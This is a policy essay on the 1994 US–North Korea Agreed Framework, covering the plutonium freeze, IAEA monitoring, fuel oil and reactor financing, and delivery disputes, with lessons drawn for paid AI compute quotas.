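# Paying for a capability freeze: the 1994 US–North Korea Agreed Framework and its lessons for compute quotas

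## The 1994 bargain and the idea of a compute quota

The Agreed Framework was a four-page document that the United States and North Korea signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to stop producing plutonium, one of the two materials that can form the core of a nuclear bomb, and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitor the idle plants. The United States agreed to arrange the construction of two nuclear power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons, to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready, and to move toward normal political and economic relations. The plutonium freeze held for eight years and ended in December 2002, during a dispute over a secret programme to produce the other bomb material, enriched uranium.

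The case bears on artificial intelligence because a limit on AI could take the same form. Governments that wanted to hold back the most powerful AI systems might agree to cap each country's computing capacity, and a country with a low cap might ask for something in exchange. Like North Korea, it would then be paid for not building a dangerous capability. Would that bargain last any longer than the Korean one? Any answer drawn from the Korean case is an argument by analogy, and it has to start with what the United States and North Korea traded.

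### Two routes to bomb material

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with leftover uranium and highly radioactive waste, and a bomb-maker cannot use it until it is separated out. In this step, called reprocessing, operators work behind thick shielding to cut up the fuel rods, dissolve them in acid and extract the plutonium chemically. The plutonium route therefore requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant, both of which are large and hard to conceal.

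North Korea had both a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex north of Pyongyang. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the small reactor, with an electrical output of 5 megawatts, began operating in 1986, and work on the reprocessing plant started around 1987. The reactor burned natural uranium and used graphite to slow its neutrons, so North Korea could run it without enriching uranium. Two larger reactors of the same type were under construction, a 50-megawatt one at Yongbyon and a 200-megawatt one at Taechon.

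Producing enriched uranium does not require a reactor. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share, generally to around 90 per cent for weapons. The usual method feeds uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. These cylinders spin fast enough to push the slightly heavier uranium-238 toward the wall, so each one passes slightly richer gas to the next. A centrifuge hall gives off little heat and almost no radiation, and it fits inside an ordinary industrial building, so an inspector posted at a reactor would learn nothing about it.

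The reactors offered in 1994 were light-water reactors, which use ordinary water instead of the graphite used in North Korea's reactors. They run on low-enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to buy abroad. Operators must also shut them down to change the fuel, and outsiders can notice a shutdown. American officials called the type "proliferation-resistant", but it still makes plutonium, so it makes proliferation harder but not impossible.

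The legal basis is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards, which are the accounting, seals, cameras and visits the agency uses to check nuclear material. Article III, as quoted by the IAEA, extends safeguards to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities". A state first declares what it has, and the agency must then establish that the declaration is correct and complete. Completeness is much harder to check. Members may leave the treaty on three months' notice.

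### The crisis of 1993–94

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 but took more than six years to bring a safeguards agreement into force. In May 1992 it declared seven sites and about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had extracted from 89 defective fuel rods in 1989. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022* (2022) records that by late 1993 American intelligence agencies estimated the true amount at about 12 kilograms. That is some 130 times the declared amount and enough for one or two bombs.

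The IAEA itself became suspicious because its chemical analysis showed a mismatch between the plutonium that North Korea presented and the waste that should have come from the same work, which suggested that more plutonium existed. American satellite pictures then showed two undeclared structures of the kind that usually store nuclear waste. According to a United Nations account, the North Koreans had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage, and refused a visit on the grounds that the buildings were military. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, demanded a "special inspection", the procedure for sites that a state has not opened voluntarily, but North Korea refused that too.

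North Korea answered the charge in a paper for the treaty's 1995 conference, which the United Nations (1995) circulated. It wrote that it had put solution from a basic extraction experiment into the waste tank, that it had explained this to Blix in May 1992, and that Blix had inflated unconfirmed "inconsistencies" into fact. Inspectors might have tested this account by looking inside the two buildings, but they never got to, and the IAEA never managed to verify the original declaration.

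On 12 March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the decision in June, one day before it would have taken effect, after talks in which the United States gave assurances against the use of force. The talks continued into the next spring. In May 1994 a more urgent problem arose when operators at Yongbyon hastily unloaded the small reactor's fuel in a way that kept the IAEA from working out the core's history. The agency had wanted to know whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel, as North Korea claimed, or whether an earlier load had yielded plutonium. The rods were also dangerous in themselves. A former Pentagon official recalled in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) that they held "six or so bombs' worth" of plutonium.

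The same official said that William Perry, the secretary of defence, then ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon from the air with conventional weapons. Nobody expected the conflict to end with a strike. The Pentagon estimated that a war would cause 52,000 American casualties in its first three months, according to The Week's *Pentagon documents reveal how America once planned for a nuclear war*. South Korea's defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, had warned Perry in April that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", in a conversation published by the National Security Archive (2014). Washington was meanwhile seeking United Nations sanctions, which North Korea had said it would treat as a declaration of war. On 16 June, President Bill Clinton decided to reinforce the American troops in South Korea.

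Former president Jimmy Carter had crossed into North Korea the day before, as a private citizen. When he asked, advisers to Kim Il Sung, the country's leader, told him they had been making plans for war, according to the BBC's *When Carter met Kim*. Kim offered to freeze the nuclear programme and keep the inspectors in place if the Americans would hold another round of talks. A memo to Clinton of 18 June, released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), shows that the White House thought the freeze looked new. Much of the rest was familiar, since North Korea had asked before for a package of diplomatic recognition and light-water reactors. Clinton's conditions for talks were that North Korea not refuel the reactor, not reprocess the rods it had just removed, and let the inspectors and their equipment keep working. North Korea accepted. Kim died in July and his son Kim Jong Il succeeded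 him, but the negotiations continued.

Kim made his offer while the United States was preparing sanctions and considering reinforcements, so the episode cannot show what the promise of reactors would have achieved without the threat. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* therefore simplifies a little when it says that the United States tried for nearly three years to coerce North Korea and failed, "then it tried cooperation and succeeded".

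### What each side promised

The table follows the wording of PA-X's *Agreed Framework* (1994), the copy of the text in a database of peace agreements.

| Party | Obligation | Date or condition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Arrange light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, through an international consortium | Best efforts at a supply contract within six months; target date 2003 |
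| United States | Arrange heavy fuel oil to offset the energy that the freeze cost North Korea | First deliveries within three months, rising to 500,000 tons a year, until the first reactor is complete |
| United States | Give formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons | No date |
| North Korea | Freeze its graphite-moderated reactors and related facilities, under IAEA monitoring | Within one month |
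| North Korea | Dismantle those facilities | Complete when the reactor project is complete |
| North Korea | Cooperate with the United States on safe storage of the spent fuel, and on disposal without reprocessing in North Korea | Storage during construction of the new reactors |
| North Korea | Remain in the NPT and come into full compliance with safeguards, including the account of its past nuclear material | Full compliance when a "significant portion" of the reactor project is complete, before key nuclear components arrive |
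| North Korea | Take steps to implement the 1992 declaration on a nuclear-free peninsula, and talk with South Korea | No date |
| Both | Reduce barriers to trade and investment | Within three months |
| Both | Open liaison offices, and later exchange ambassadors | After technical talks; as progress allows |

Supplementary schedules filled in some of the quantities. For example, the first instalment of oil was 150,000 tons by October 1995, according to *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*, a summary by NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit.

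The table shows that North Korea had to act first, within a month, and American officials stressed this when they defended the deal. One negotiator said in testimony preserved by the Nautilus Institute (2015) that because "the burden of up front performance falls on the North", the United States would still be ahead if the agreement broke down before the reactors were finished. That was true, but what North Korea did in the first month was reversible, because it stopped its plants without giving them up. The fuel rods stayed in the country, the dismantling would come years later, and the dispute over the missing plutonium could wait until the reactors were well advanced, so each side still held what the other wanted most.

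The Agreed Framework describes the oil as an offset for "energy foregone". North Korea agreed to do without 255 megawatts of capacity, but only 5 of those came from a reactor that had ever run. The rest were to come from two reactors still under construction. In exchange, it was to receive reactors with about eight times the capacity of all three combined.

Clinton (1994), in *Remarks on the Nuclear Agreement With North Korea*, told reporters that the deal "does not rely on trust", since the IAEA would certify compliance. This was true of the frozen plants but not of enrichment, which the Framework never mentions by name. The text covers enrichment only by referring to the 1992 declaration, in which the two Koreas had renounced both reprocessing and enrichment plants, and it gives inspectors no way to look for a centrifuge hall in the meantime.

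North Korea also had to trust the United States to deliver. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that the Framework was an executive agreement. The president could therefore conclude it alone but depended on Congress to carry it out. In *Letter of Assurances in Connection with the Agreed Framework*, Clinton (1994) promised Kim Jong Il that he would use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. If either failed to arrive through no fault of North Korea, he would seek to provide it from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". Neither the letter nor the Framework set any penalty for late delivery.

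### Timeline, 1994 to 2006

Most of these dates come from the chronology already cited and from the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* (2022).

- **21 October 1994:** The United States and North Korea sign the Agreed Framework.
- **28 November 1994:** The IAEA confirms the freeze.
- **January 1995:** The first fuel oil reaches North Korea.
- **9 March 1995:** The United States, South Korea and Japan found the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), the consortium that is to supply the oil and build the reactors.
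- **15 December 1995:** KEDO and North Korea sign the reactor supply agreement.
- **27 April 1996:** An American contractor begins sealing the spent fuel rods in canisters.
- **31 August 1998:** North Korea fires a long-range rocket over Japan.
- **15 December 1999:** KEDO signs the main construction contract for the reactors.
- **7 August 2002:** Builders pour the first concrete for the first reactor.
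- **16 October 2002:** The United States announces that North Korea has admitted to a secret enrichment programme; North Korea later denies the admission.
- **14 November 2002:** KEDO suspends the oil deliveries.
- **12 December 2002:** North Korea announces that it will restart its frozen plants.
- **31 December 2002:** The IAEA's inspectors leave on North Korea's orders.
- **10 January 2003:** North Korea announces its withdrawal from the NPT.
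- **1 December 2003:** KEDO suspends work on the reactors.
- **31 May 2006:** KEDO ends the reactor project.
- **9 October 2006:** North Korea tests a nuclear device for the first time.

### Compute, and why a state might want payment for a quota

Compute is the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems. Most of it consists of specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Engineers measure it as a stock (the number and power of the chips someone holds) or as work done (the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, for instance in training one model). A compute quota is an agreed ceiling on the AI compute that a state may hold or use. A ceiling on holdings requires someone to count the chips. A ceiling on use lets the state keep its chips, but someone must then know how it is using them.

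In a paid quota, a state receives compensation for staying under its ceiling. The argument for paying is that quotas would probably be unequal, because an equal ceiling low enough to bind everyone would require the largest cuts from the countries with the most chips, which would be reluctant to make them. A state with a smaller quota would give up some of the science, industry and military strength it might have drawn from AI, and it might have to rent AI services from the rivals whose larger quotas it had accepted. North Korea's negotiators made a similar claim about electricity, and the Americans accepted it. The loss would be far greater with compute. A 5-megawatt reactor supplied very little electricity, whereas the chips that train a dangerous model can also do a great deal of ordinary, useful work.

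How much to pay depends on a baseline, the capacity a state would have reached without the agreement. Suppose a state holds 20 units of compute, accepts a quota of 40, and says that it would otherwise have reached 100. It will want payment for 60 units it has not built. If it really planned to stop at 50, it should be paid for only 10. North Korea's two unfinished reactors posed a milder version of this problem, because inspectors could visit the building sites.

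Anyone who designs a paid quota therefore faces three questions raised by the 1994 agreement. Will the payer deliver? North Korea's freeze was due within a month, while the promised reactors were about nine years away and depended on money that no legislature had yet approved. Will the recipient hide some of its capacity while inspectors count what it has declared? And will payment reward states for creating a threat? North Korea could bargain with its reactor, reprocessing plant and plutonium-bearing spent fuel, an option that countries without such plants didn't have.

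## What the plutonium freeze stopped and how it was checked

The plutonium freeze covered five facilities: the 5-megawatt reactor, the two larger reactors under construction, the reprocessing plant, and a plant that made fresh fuel rods. North Korea also promised not to reprocess the roughly 8,000 spent rods from the small reactor. Those rods already contained plutonium, so they were much closer to supplying a bomb than the largest reactor, which was still being built.

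### What each facility could produce

The more heat a reactor generates, the more plutonium it makes. For reactors of the North Korean type, Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, estimated a year's output of weapons-grade plutonium like this:

kilograms of plutonium = thermal power in megawatts × capacity factor × 365 × 0.0009

The capacity factor is the heat a reactor produces in a year as a share of what it would produce at constant full power. The last number is the kilograms of plutonium formed per megawatt-day of heat. The small reactor, known by its electrical output of 5 megawatts, produced about 25 megawatts of heat. Albright thought its operators could sustain a capacity factor of 80 per cent at best, which gives about 6.6 kilograms of plutonium a year. At 60 per cent, close to the historical average for commercial reactors of this type, the reactor would make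 about 5 kilograms a year.

Converting kilograms of plutonium into a number of bombs requires two more assumptions. An estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *North Korea's Weapons Programs* assumes that each simple early bomb needs 5 to 8 kilograms and that 10 to 30 per cent of the plutonium is left in the waste during reprocessing. Both counts in the table start from Albright's figures. The high count assumes 5 kilograms per bomb and no losses, which is roughly the rate Albright used, and the low count assumes 8 kilograms and a 30 per cent loss.

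| Facility | State in October 1994 | Plutonium | Bombs, high count | Bombs, low count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-megawatt reactor | Shut down and unloaded | 5–6.6 kg a year | 1–1.3 a year | 0.4–0.6 a year |
| 50-megawatt reactor | Under construction | 40–53 kg a year | 8–11 a year | 3.5–4.6 a year |
| 200-megawatt reactor | Under construction | 140–180 kg a year, if run for weapons | 28–36 a year | 12–16 a year |
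| Spent fuel rods | In a cooling pond | About 25 kg in all | 5 in all | 2 in all |

The largest reactor dominates the table, and experts disagreed about its purpose. Albright believed that North Korea meant it to produce electricity, in which case the fuel would have stayed in the core longer and the reactor would have made 90 to 120 kilograms a year of "reactor-grade" plutonium, which can explode but which bomb designers like less. The Nautilus Institute's *Setting the Record Straight about Plutonium Production in North Korea* says that all three reactors were designed for weapons-grade material. Published totals vary accordingly. In *Normalization by Other Means* (2020), Christopher Lawrence, a Georgetown University scholar, gives about thirty bombs' worth a year for the three reactors together. Fox News' *U.S. Fears Nuclear Weapons Production Line in North Korea* gives more than fifty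 a year for the two unfinished ones alone, based on 600 pounds (about 270 kilograms) of plutonium, which exceeds Albright's maximum for the pair.

The figure for the spent rods is also uncertain because nobody outside North Korea knew how hard the reactor had run. Albright estimated 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8. The Congressional Research Service (2005) later attributed six or eight weapons to the same rods, which would mean only 3 to 4 kilograms of plutonium per weapon if the rods held 25.

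The reprocessing plant was 180 metres long and six storeys high, and in 1992 it had one working line of equipment. Albright estimated that this line could handle up to 160 tonnes of fuel a year, enough to process all the spent rods in about three and a half months. Reprocessing those rods was the most urgent thing the freeze prevented in the autumn of 1994.

### Seals, cameras and canisters

The IAEA had not signed the Agreed Framework, so the United Nations Security Council asked it in November 1994 to monitor the freeze. Inspectors toured the five facilities from 23 to 28 November, confirmed that the working plants had shut down and construction had stopped, and then stayed in the country continuously. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing agency of the US Congress, describes their work there.

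Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency relied mainly on seals, which they fixed to equipment throughout the plants and checked often for tampering. Video cameras also covered some areas. Where North Korea would not allow a seal, inspectors could visit at 20 minutes' to an hour's notice. At the two unfinished reactors, they photographed the construction in 1994, then returned a few times a year to take new pictures and compare them. Operators could move nuclear material or maintain equipment only while inspectors watched or under some other arrangement with the agency.

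That last rule let North Korea keep its plants in working order. In the reprocessing plant, machines called mixer-settlers separate plutonium from uranium and waste. North Korea told the IAEA that it had to run them regularly so they would still work if the Agreed Framework collapsed. The agency allowed a brief run each month under observation, but it could not be sure the machines stayed off the rest of the time. It planned to install sensors in mid-1998 to detect the motors' vibration and magnetic signals.

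Sealing the spent rods was not enough, because their magnesium-alloy casing corrodes in water and the uranium metal inside can catch fire in air. Operators normally reprocess such fuel within a few years, so Albright warned in 1994 that safety alone might make it hard for North Korea to keep its promise not to reprocess. The United States removed that reason to reprocess by sending a team to pack the rods into canisters, a job known as canning. Work began in April 1996, and the team had packed about 95 per cent of the fuel by the end of January 1998. American officials expected to finish that spring, but the Arms Control Association dates completion to April 2000. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1997) put the cost of the storage effort at $25.8 million.

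Inspectors watched the canning and took measurements to confirm that the rods were real spent fuel, but North Korea did not let them measure how much plutonium the rods contained. The canisters then went back into the pond at Yongbyon, in the same complex as the reprocessing plant. They were to be removed later, but nobody had agreed to pay for it.

### What the inspectors could not check

GAO reported that the IAEA was confident operations and construction had stopped at all five facilities. Its complaints concerned other parts of the freeze.

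The freeze also covered components made for the unfinished reactors, and the IAEA wanted to know how many existed and where they were. North Korea said it had made only about half of the graphite blocks for the 50-megawatt reactor and none for the 200-megawatt one. This was odd, since the American defence secretary had testified in January 1995 that the 50-megawatt reactor was due to be finished that year, and all its parts should have been ready by then. North Korea replied that it had stopped making the blocks in July 1993, when it began discussing light-water reactors with the United States, but the IAEA could not rule out a hidden store.

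Evidence from after the collapse gives that suspicion some support. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) draws on visits that Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, made to North Korea between 2004 and 2010. In 2005 Ri Hong Sop, the director of Yongbyon, told the visitors that the core of the 50-megawatt reactor and other components, which inspectors had spent years asking about, already existed somewhere other than Yongbyon. North Korea may have made them after 2002, or Ri may have been exaggerating.

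The liquid waste from reprocessing was a second worry. It sat in tanks connected to pipes that inspectors could not reach, so seals and cameras could not show whether anyone was draining or diluting it. The IAEA asked repeatedly to install instruments that would track the liquid's level and density. North Korea refused, saying the valves were closed. It also refused to let inspectors wipe surfaces for radioactive traces, a routine measure elsewhere, and allowed access to some support buildings only case by case.

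American officials told GAO that none of this endangered the agreement, because the plants were idle and the officials had seen no evidence that North Korea was misusing the support buildings. They were right about plutonium production, since inspectors living beside the plants would have noticed a running reactor or reprocessing line. The inspectors' rights outside the listed sites were much weaker. They visited only places North Korea had declared, which were a research reactor, a store of fuel rods and about thirty places with small amounts of nuclear material. The Agreed Framework did not yet require North Korea to accept special inspections of undeclared sites, which it had refused in 1993.

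The IAEA and North Korea also disagreed about the legal basis for the inspections. The IAEA held that their 1992 safeguards agreement was still in force and gave it broad rights. North Korea said the agreement did not currently apply to the frozen plants and that it owed the inspectors only what the Agreed Framework required.

### The postponed account of the past

This mattered most for the question that had started the crisis, which was how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992. IAEA chemists had tested traces from the reprocessing plant for americium, which builds up at a known rate as plutonium ages and so shows when the plutonium was separated. Albright reports that the results pointed to separate rounds of reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991, although North Korea had declared only one. The tests could not measure how much plutonium the reprocessing produced.

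To estimate the amount of plutonium, investigators had to know how much fuel operators had removed from the small reactor during a shutdown of about 70 days in 1989. Albright calculated that they could have removed between half the core and all of it, containing 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook*, the State Department estimated 6 to 8 kilograms, while the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 8 to 9. The dispute was therefore about whether North Korea had enough plutonium for no bombs, one, or perhaps two.

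The rods unloaded in 1994 could have helped to show whether North Korea had replaced fuel in 1989, because original rods would have spent eight years in the reactor and replacements only five. The IAEA had wanted to take a few hundred rods from known positions and work out their history from the radioactive products inside them, but the hasty unloading had destroyed the record of those positions. Inspectors could measure the total plutonium in the rods at any time, but some of the other isotopes they needed were decaying. Eventually they would have to ship rods abroad and cut them up, at much greater cost.

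Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea did not have to account for its past production until much of the first light-water reactor was built, which American officials expected to happen in about 1999. From 1995 the IAEA warned that without an early agreement to preserve the evidence, any chance of verifying North Korea's declaration "might be lost". North Korea replied that the agency's requests were premature and that it would provide the information when the time came. The State Department argued that full cooperation with the inspectors implied preserving the evidence, but GAO found no such requirement in the Framework or later agreements.

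The officials who had negotiated the deal defended the delay as the best they could get. They said North Korea would not move on the point and saw the unanswered questions as leverage to make the United States deliver. Critics replied that the arrangement rewarded North Korea for breaking the treaty and let it renegotiate its obligations. The trade looks sensible, because the Americans put off learning about one or two possible bombs to stop the production of many more. Their worse mistake was failing to secure the evidence in the meantime. A clause that let inspectors measure the rods during canning and monitor the waste tanks would have made the delay far less damaging, although North Korea might well have refused it.

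### How many bombs the freeze prevented

The most reliable estimate is for the small reactor, since it already existed. At Albright's 5 kilograms a year, it would have made about 40 kilograms of plutonium between 1995 and the end of 2002, enough for eight bombs on the high count and three or four on the low one. Its later output suggests this rate was realistic. Braun and colleagues estimate that the fuel it burned between early 2003 and March 2005 yielded 10 to 14 kilograms.

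Much larger claims about what the freeze prevented depend on the unfinished reactors. The Arms Control Association reports that Thomas Hubbard, an American diplomat, concluded in 2003 that North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then without the Agreed Framework. Hubbard was also critical of North Korea. As US ambassador in Seoul, he said in a February 2003 interview for PBS's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* that North Korea had violated the agreement.

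We can test the figure using Albright's 1994 projection. He assumed that the 50-megawatt reactor would start in 1997 and the 200-megawatt one in 1998, that each would take three years to reach full power, and that all three reactors would run at 60 per cent of capacity. The first row below shows his total for the end of 2003, including the plutonium in the 1994 rods. The other rows use his method with the larger reactors delayed or left out.

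| Construction without the freeze | Plutonium by end of 2003 | Bombs, high count | Bombs, low count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both larger reactors start on Albright's dates | 760 kg | 152 | 67 |
| Both start three years later | 370 kg | 74 | 32 |
| 50-megawatt reactor on time, 200-megawatt never finished | 310 kg | 62 | 27 |
| 50-megawatt reactor three years late, 200-megawatt never finished | 190 kg | 38 | 17 |
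| Neither finished | 70 kg | 14 | 6 |

Hubbard's estimate of 100 bombs falls inside the range only in the first row, where the 200-megawatt reactor at Taechon supplies almost 60 per cent of the plutonium. If North Korea had run that reactor for weapons-grade material, it would have had enough for about 93 bombs on the high count even with a three-year delay. Either way, the estimate depends on the Taechon reactor, which was the furthest from completion. Ri said that builders had been working on it for only two years when the freeze began, and North Korea itself said it had no graphite blocks.

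The 50-megawatt reactor was further along, but it is unclear how far. Ri put it within a year of completion. In 1994 Perry, the defence secretary, said it would take a few more years, although by January 1995 it was expected to be finished that year. Satellite pictures showed that builders had laid only part of the foundations for its two cooling towers. Albright noted that the pace of the work had depended partly on the supply of concrete, and the country's economy was shrinking.

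All of the rows also give high estimates because they count plutonium as soon as it forms. By the end of 2003 some of it would still have been inside reactors or cooling ponds, and North Korea would have had to expand its reprocessing line to handle fuel from Taechon. A range of roughly 15 to 60 bombs is easier to defend than 100, which Hubbard offered as an upper limit.

Even that range holds only if North Korea would have kept building undisturbed. Without a deal, the United States might have carried out its plan to bomb Yongbyon, risking war. The baseline for a compute quota would be just as uncertain.

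### What could restart and what could not

Lawrence uses a different measure, writing that North Korea had effectively given up more than 98 per cent of its "emerging" plutonium complex by the time the Agreed Framework collapsed. He cites the report he co-wrote with Braun and colleagues. The figure matches the two abandoned reactors' share of total electrical capacity, which is 250 of 255 megawatts. Their share of potential plutonium output is similar, at about 96 or 97 per cent.

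The 98 per cent figure depends heavily on the baseline. Nearly all of it was capacity that North Korea had never had, and counting it as given up assumes, as Hubbard did, that both reactors would otherwise have been finished. North Korea lost almost none of the plutonium capacity that was working in 1994. Ri told the Stanford visitors that his staff had maintained the small reactor throughout the freeze. They also had fresh fuel stored from before 1994, and the reactor was running again within weeks of the inspectors' departure, which surprised many analysts. The reprocessing plant still worked, and the canned rods were stored beside it.

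The two larger reactors were not maintained in this way. When Hecker's group drove past the 50-megawatt reactor in January 2004, the building was in disrepair and the cranes were gone. But in 2005 Ri said a design study had found that work could resume on the same site with much of the original equipment. A year later his staff were still removing rust, and he complained that factories elsewhere in the country had not recovered and that North Korea could import almost nothing. By August 2007 the visitors had concluded that both large reactors were probably unsalvageable, and in November 2010 they saw workers tearing down the 50-megawatt one. No work had been done on the other reactor, at Taechon, since 1994, and Ri thought it would probably be cheaper to start again.

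The larger reactors therefore decayed beyond repair over more than a decade, and the freeze covered eight years of that time. Lawrence dates the loss to the agreement's collapse, but in 2005 North Korea still thought it could finish one of them. The freeze did stop construction in the years when the reactors were closest to completion. This was a lasting gain, though no one can reliably estimate how many bombs it prevented. Braun and colleagues caution that North Korea kept the knowledge, and probably the materials, to build another 50-megawatt reactor from scratch.

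## How the fuel oil and reactors were paid for, delivered and disputed

The United States had promised North Korea fuel oil and two reactors in return for the plutonium freeze. The oil cost $50 million to $90 million in most years, and American taxpayers covered most of it. The reactors had a budget of about $4.6 billion, most of which South Korea and Japan agreed to lend. The oil usually arrived a few months late. The reactors fell years behind, and builders didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002, although the target date for completion was 2003.

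### Why heavy fuel oil

Heavy fuel oil is what remains of crude oil after refiners remove petrol, diesel and other light fuels. Power stations, heating plants and ships burn it. Pentagon officials told GAO that refiners could extract very little more petrol, diesel or kerosene from it, so it was a fairly safe fuel to give a country with a large army.

The figure of 500,000 tons a year was based on the capacity of a single power station at Sonbong, in the far north-east, which could burn that much at full output but in practice ran at about 40 per cent. The United States and North Korea therefore added other plants to receive the oil, bringing the total to seven, including a small heating plant at Yongbyon. A consultant to KEDO, the consortium that bought the oil, estimated that 500,000 tons would have met 45 per cent of the country's need for heavy fuel oil in 1996.

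A rough calculation shows how much electricity the oil could provide. A ton of heavy fuel oil releases about 40 gigajoules of heat, and a power station turns about a third of that into electricity:

500,000 tons × 40 gigajoules × ⅓ ≈ 6.7 million gigajoules a year ≈ 210 megawatts of continuous output

The three frozen reactors would have produced an average of about 200 megawatts if North Korea had finished them all and run them at 80 per cent of capacity. So from the first full year, the oil made up for the output of two reactors that North Korea had not finished building.

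### Who paid for the oil

The Clinton administration signed the Framework without asking Congress for the money. Less than three weeks later, the Republican Party, which was largely hostile to the deal, won both houses of Congress. The administration paid for the first 50,000 tons of oil, delivered in January 1995, from a Pentagon fund for emergencies. GAO concluded in 1996 that the Framework was a non-binding political agreement. State Department officials said they had chosen this form so that the United States could adjust to North Korea's behaviour. GAO warned that such agreements can pressure Congress to pay for arrangements in which it had little say.

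Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress that month that he expected an annual cost to the United States "in the range of $20 to $30 million" (quoted in Aoki, *KEDO*, 2017). According to KEDO's *Annual Report 2002* (2002), US contributions stayed in that range for two years, at $22 million in 1996 and $25 million in 1997, then rose to $50 million in 1998, about $65 million in each of the next two years, and $75 million in 2001. A few million a year went to KEDO's office costs and the rest bought oil.

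By the time of the jump in 1998, KEDO had run up debts, and other countries were giving less than the Americans had hoped. Oil prices do not explain the jump, because oil was cheaper that year than in 1996. Of the $207 million that donors had provided for oil by July 1999, the United States had given $133 million, the European Atomic Energy Community $51 million, Australia $9 million, and 21 other countries a combined $14 million. The Europeans had joined KEDO's board in 1997 in return for contributing 15 million euros a year.

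American money also came late in the year. Each oil year began in late October, but KEDO's list dates the first American contribution to 20 June in 1996, 15 May in 1997 and 1 May in 1998. KEDO bought oil on credit in the meantime. At the start of May 1997, two weeks before that year's American payment, it owed banks and oil suppliers about $46 million, roughly 70 per cent of a year's oil bill. Interest on the suppliers' credit alone cost it more than $2.2 million in 1997.

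KEDO's finances then improved for a while. Japan had put up $19 million as security for bank loans, and from June 1998 KEDO either paid cash or borrowed against that fund. By September 1999 its oil debt was down to $21 million. But KEDO had to supply a fixed quantity of oil whatever the price, and the price including freight rose from less than $86 a ton in February 1999 to an average of $162 in 2001. KEDO ended 2001 with $34 million in unpaid oil bills and loans, and it was buying from suppliers on credit again. A government that promised a fixed quantity of AI services in exchange for a compute quota would also take on the risk of rising prices.

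### Late deliveries and North Korea's response

By the end of 2001 KEDO had delivered about 3.1 million tons of fuel oil. Each year's oil was due by about 21 October. The table combines GAO's figures with KEDO's.

| Oil year | Tons delivered | Last delivery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 150,393 | October 1995 | None |
| 1996 | 500,000 | October 1996 | None |
| 1997 | 500,327 | January 1998 | 3 months |
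| 1998 | 499,910 | February 1999 | 4 months |
| 2000 | 500,000 | February 2001 | 4 months |
| 2001 | 500,000 | February 2002 | 4 months |

KEDO's running total shows that it also supplied the full amount for 1999, but only after an emergency American contribution. GAO told Congress that the United States gave KEDO an extra $18.1 million on 29 September 1999, three weeks before the deadline, because prices had risen.

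Deliveries were erratic within each year. In some months between 1995 and 1998 no oil arrived, while in October 1996 tankers brought 103,500 tons, over a fifth of the annual amount. North Korea's ports could not unload so much at once, and KEDO had paid about $3 million in waiting charges by mid-1999. North Korea caused some of the trouble by asking for last-minute changes of port, but GAO attributed the irregular shipments to KEDO's shortage of money.

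North Korea wanted firm delivery dates, including for future years. In February 1999, four years after the first tanker, KEDO gave it its first provisional schedule but warned that the timing would "depend upon the availability of funding", which legislatures had to approve.

North Korea had already shown its displeasure in 1998, when deliveries were behind schedule, by starting maintenance work at the frozen reprocessing plant. The freeze permitted supervised maintenance, but the work reminded the Americans that the plant could run again. The packing of the spent fuel rods, almost complete in January 1998, also dragged on for another two years.

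The delays in delivering fuel oil probably left few power stations short of fuel in the later years. According to KEDO, North Korea received 560,000 tons in 2001 and burned 453,000. At the end of the year it had 296,000 tons in storage, which was almost eight months' use and close to the most it could hold. These figures rely partly on North Korea's own reports of what it burned. If they are roughly right, the late deliveries damaged North Korea's confidence in the United States more than its electricity supply.

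### Checking where the oil went

North Korea was supposed to use the oil only for heating and electricity, but there were reports that it was selling some abroad. KEDO's contractor fitted flow meters at the seven plants, starting with Sonbong in August 1995. North Korean staff faxed the readings to KEDO every two weeks, and KEDO's teams visited two or three times a year on dates agreed in advance. From March 1997 the contractor added recorders that stored daily consumption figures, which the teams could download and compare with the faxes.

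The meters measured oil only as it flowed through the plants. KEDO could not track it through the railcars, pipelines, tanks and open pits between the tanker and the plants, and North Korea was free to mix it with oil from other suppliers. State Department officials had considered monitoring the storage sites but decided this was impractical because KEDO's oil would have needed its own tanks.

North Korea's unsteady electricity supply also repeatedly disabled the meters. In 1998 the meters at Chongjin did not work at all, and those in Pyongyang were out of action for 46 per cent of the year. Those two plants burned about a fifth of the oil. The meters worked almost all the time at Sonbong and Pukchang, which burned 71 per cent.

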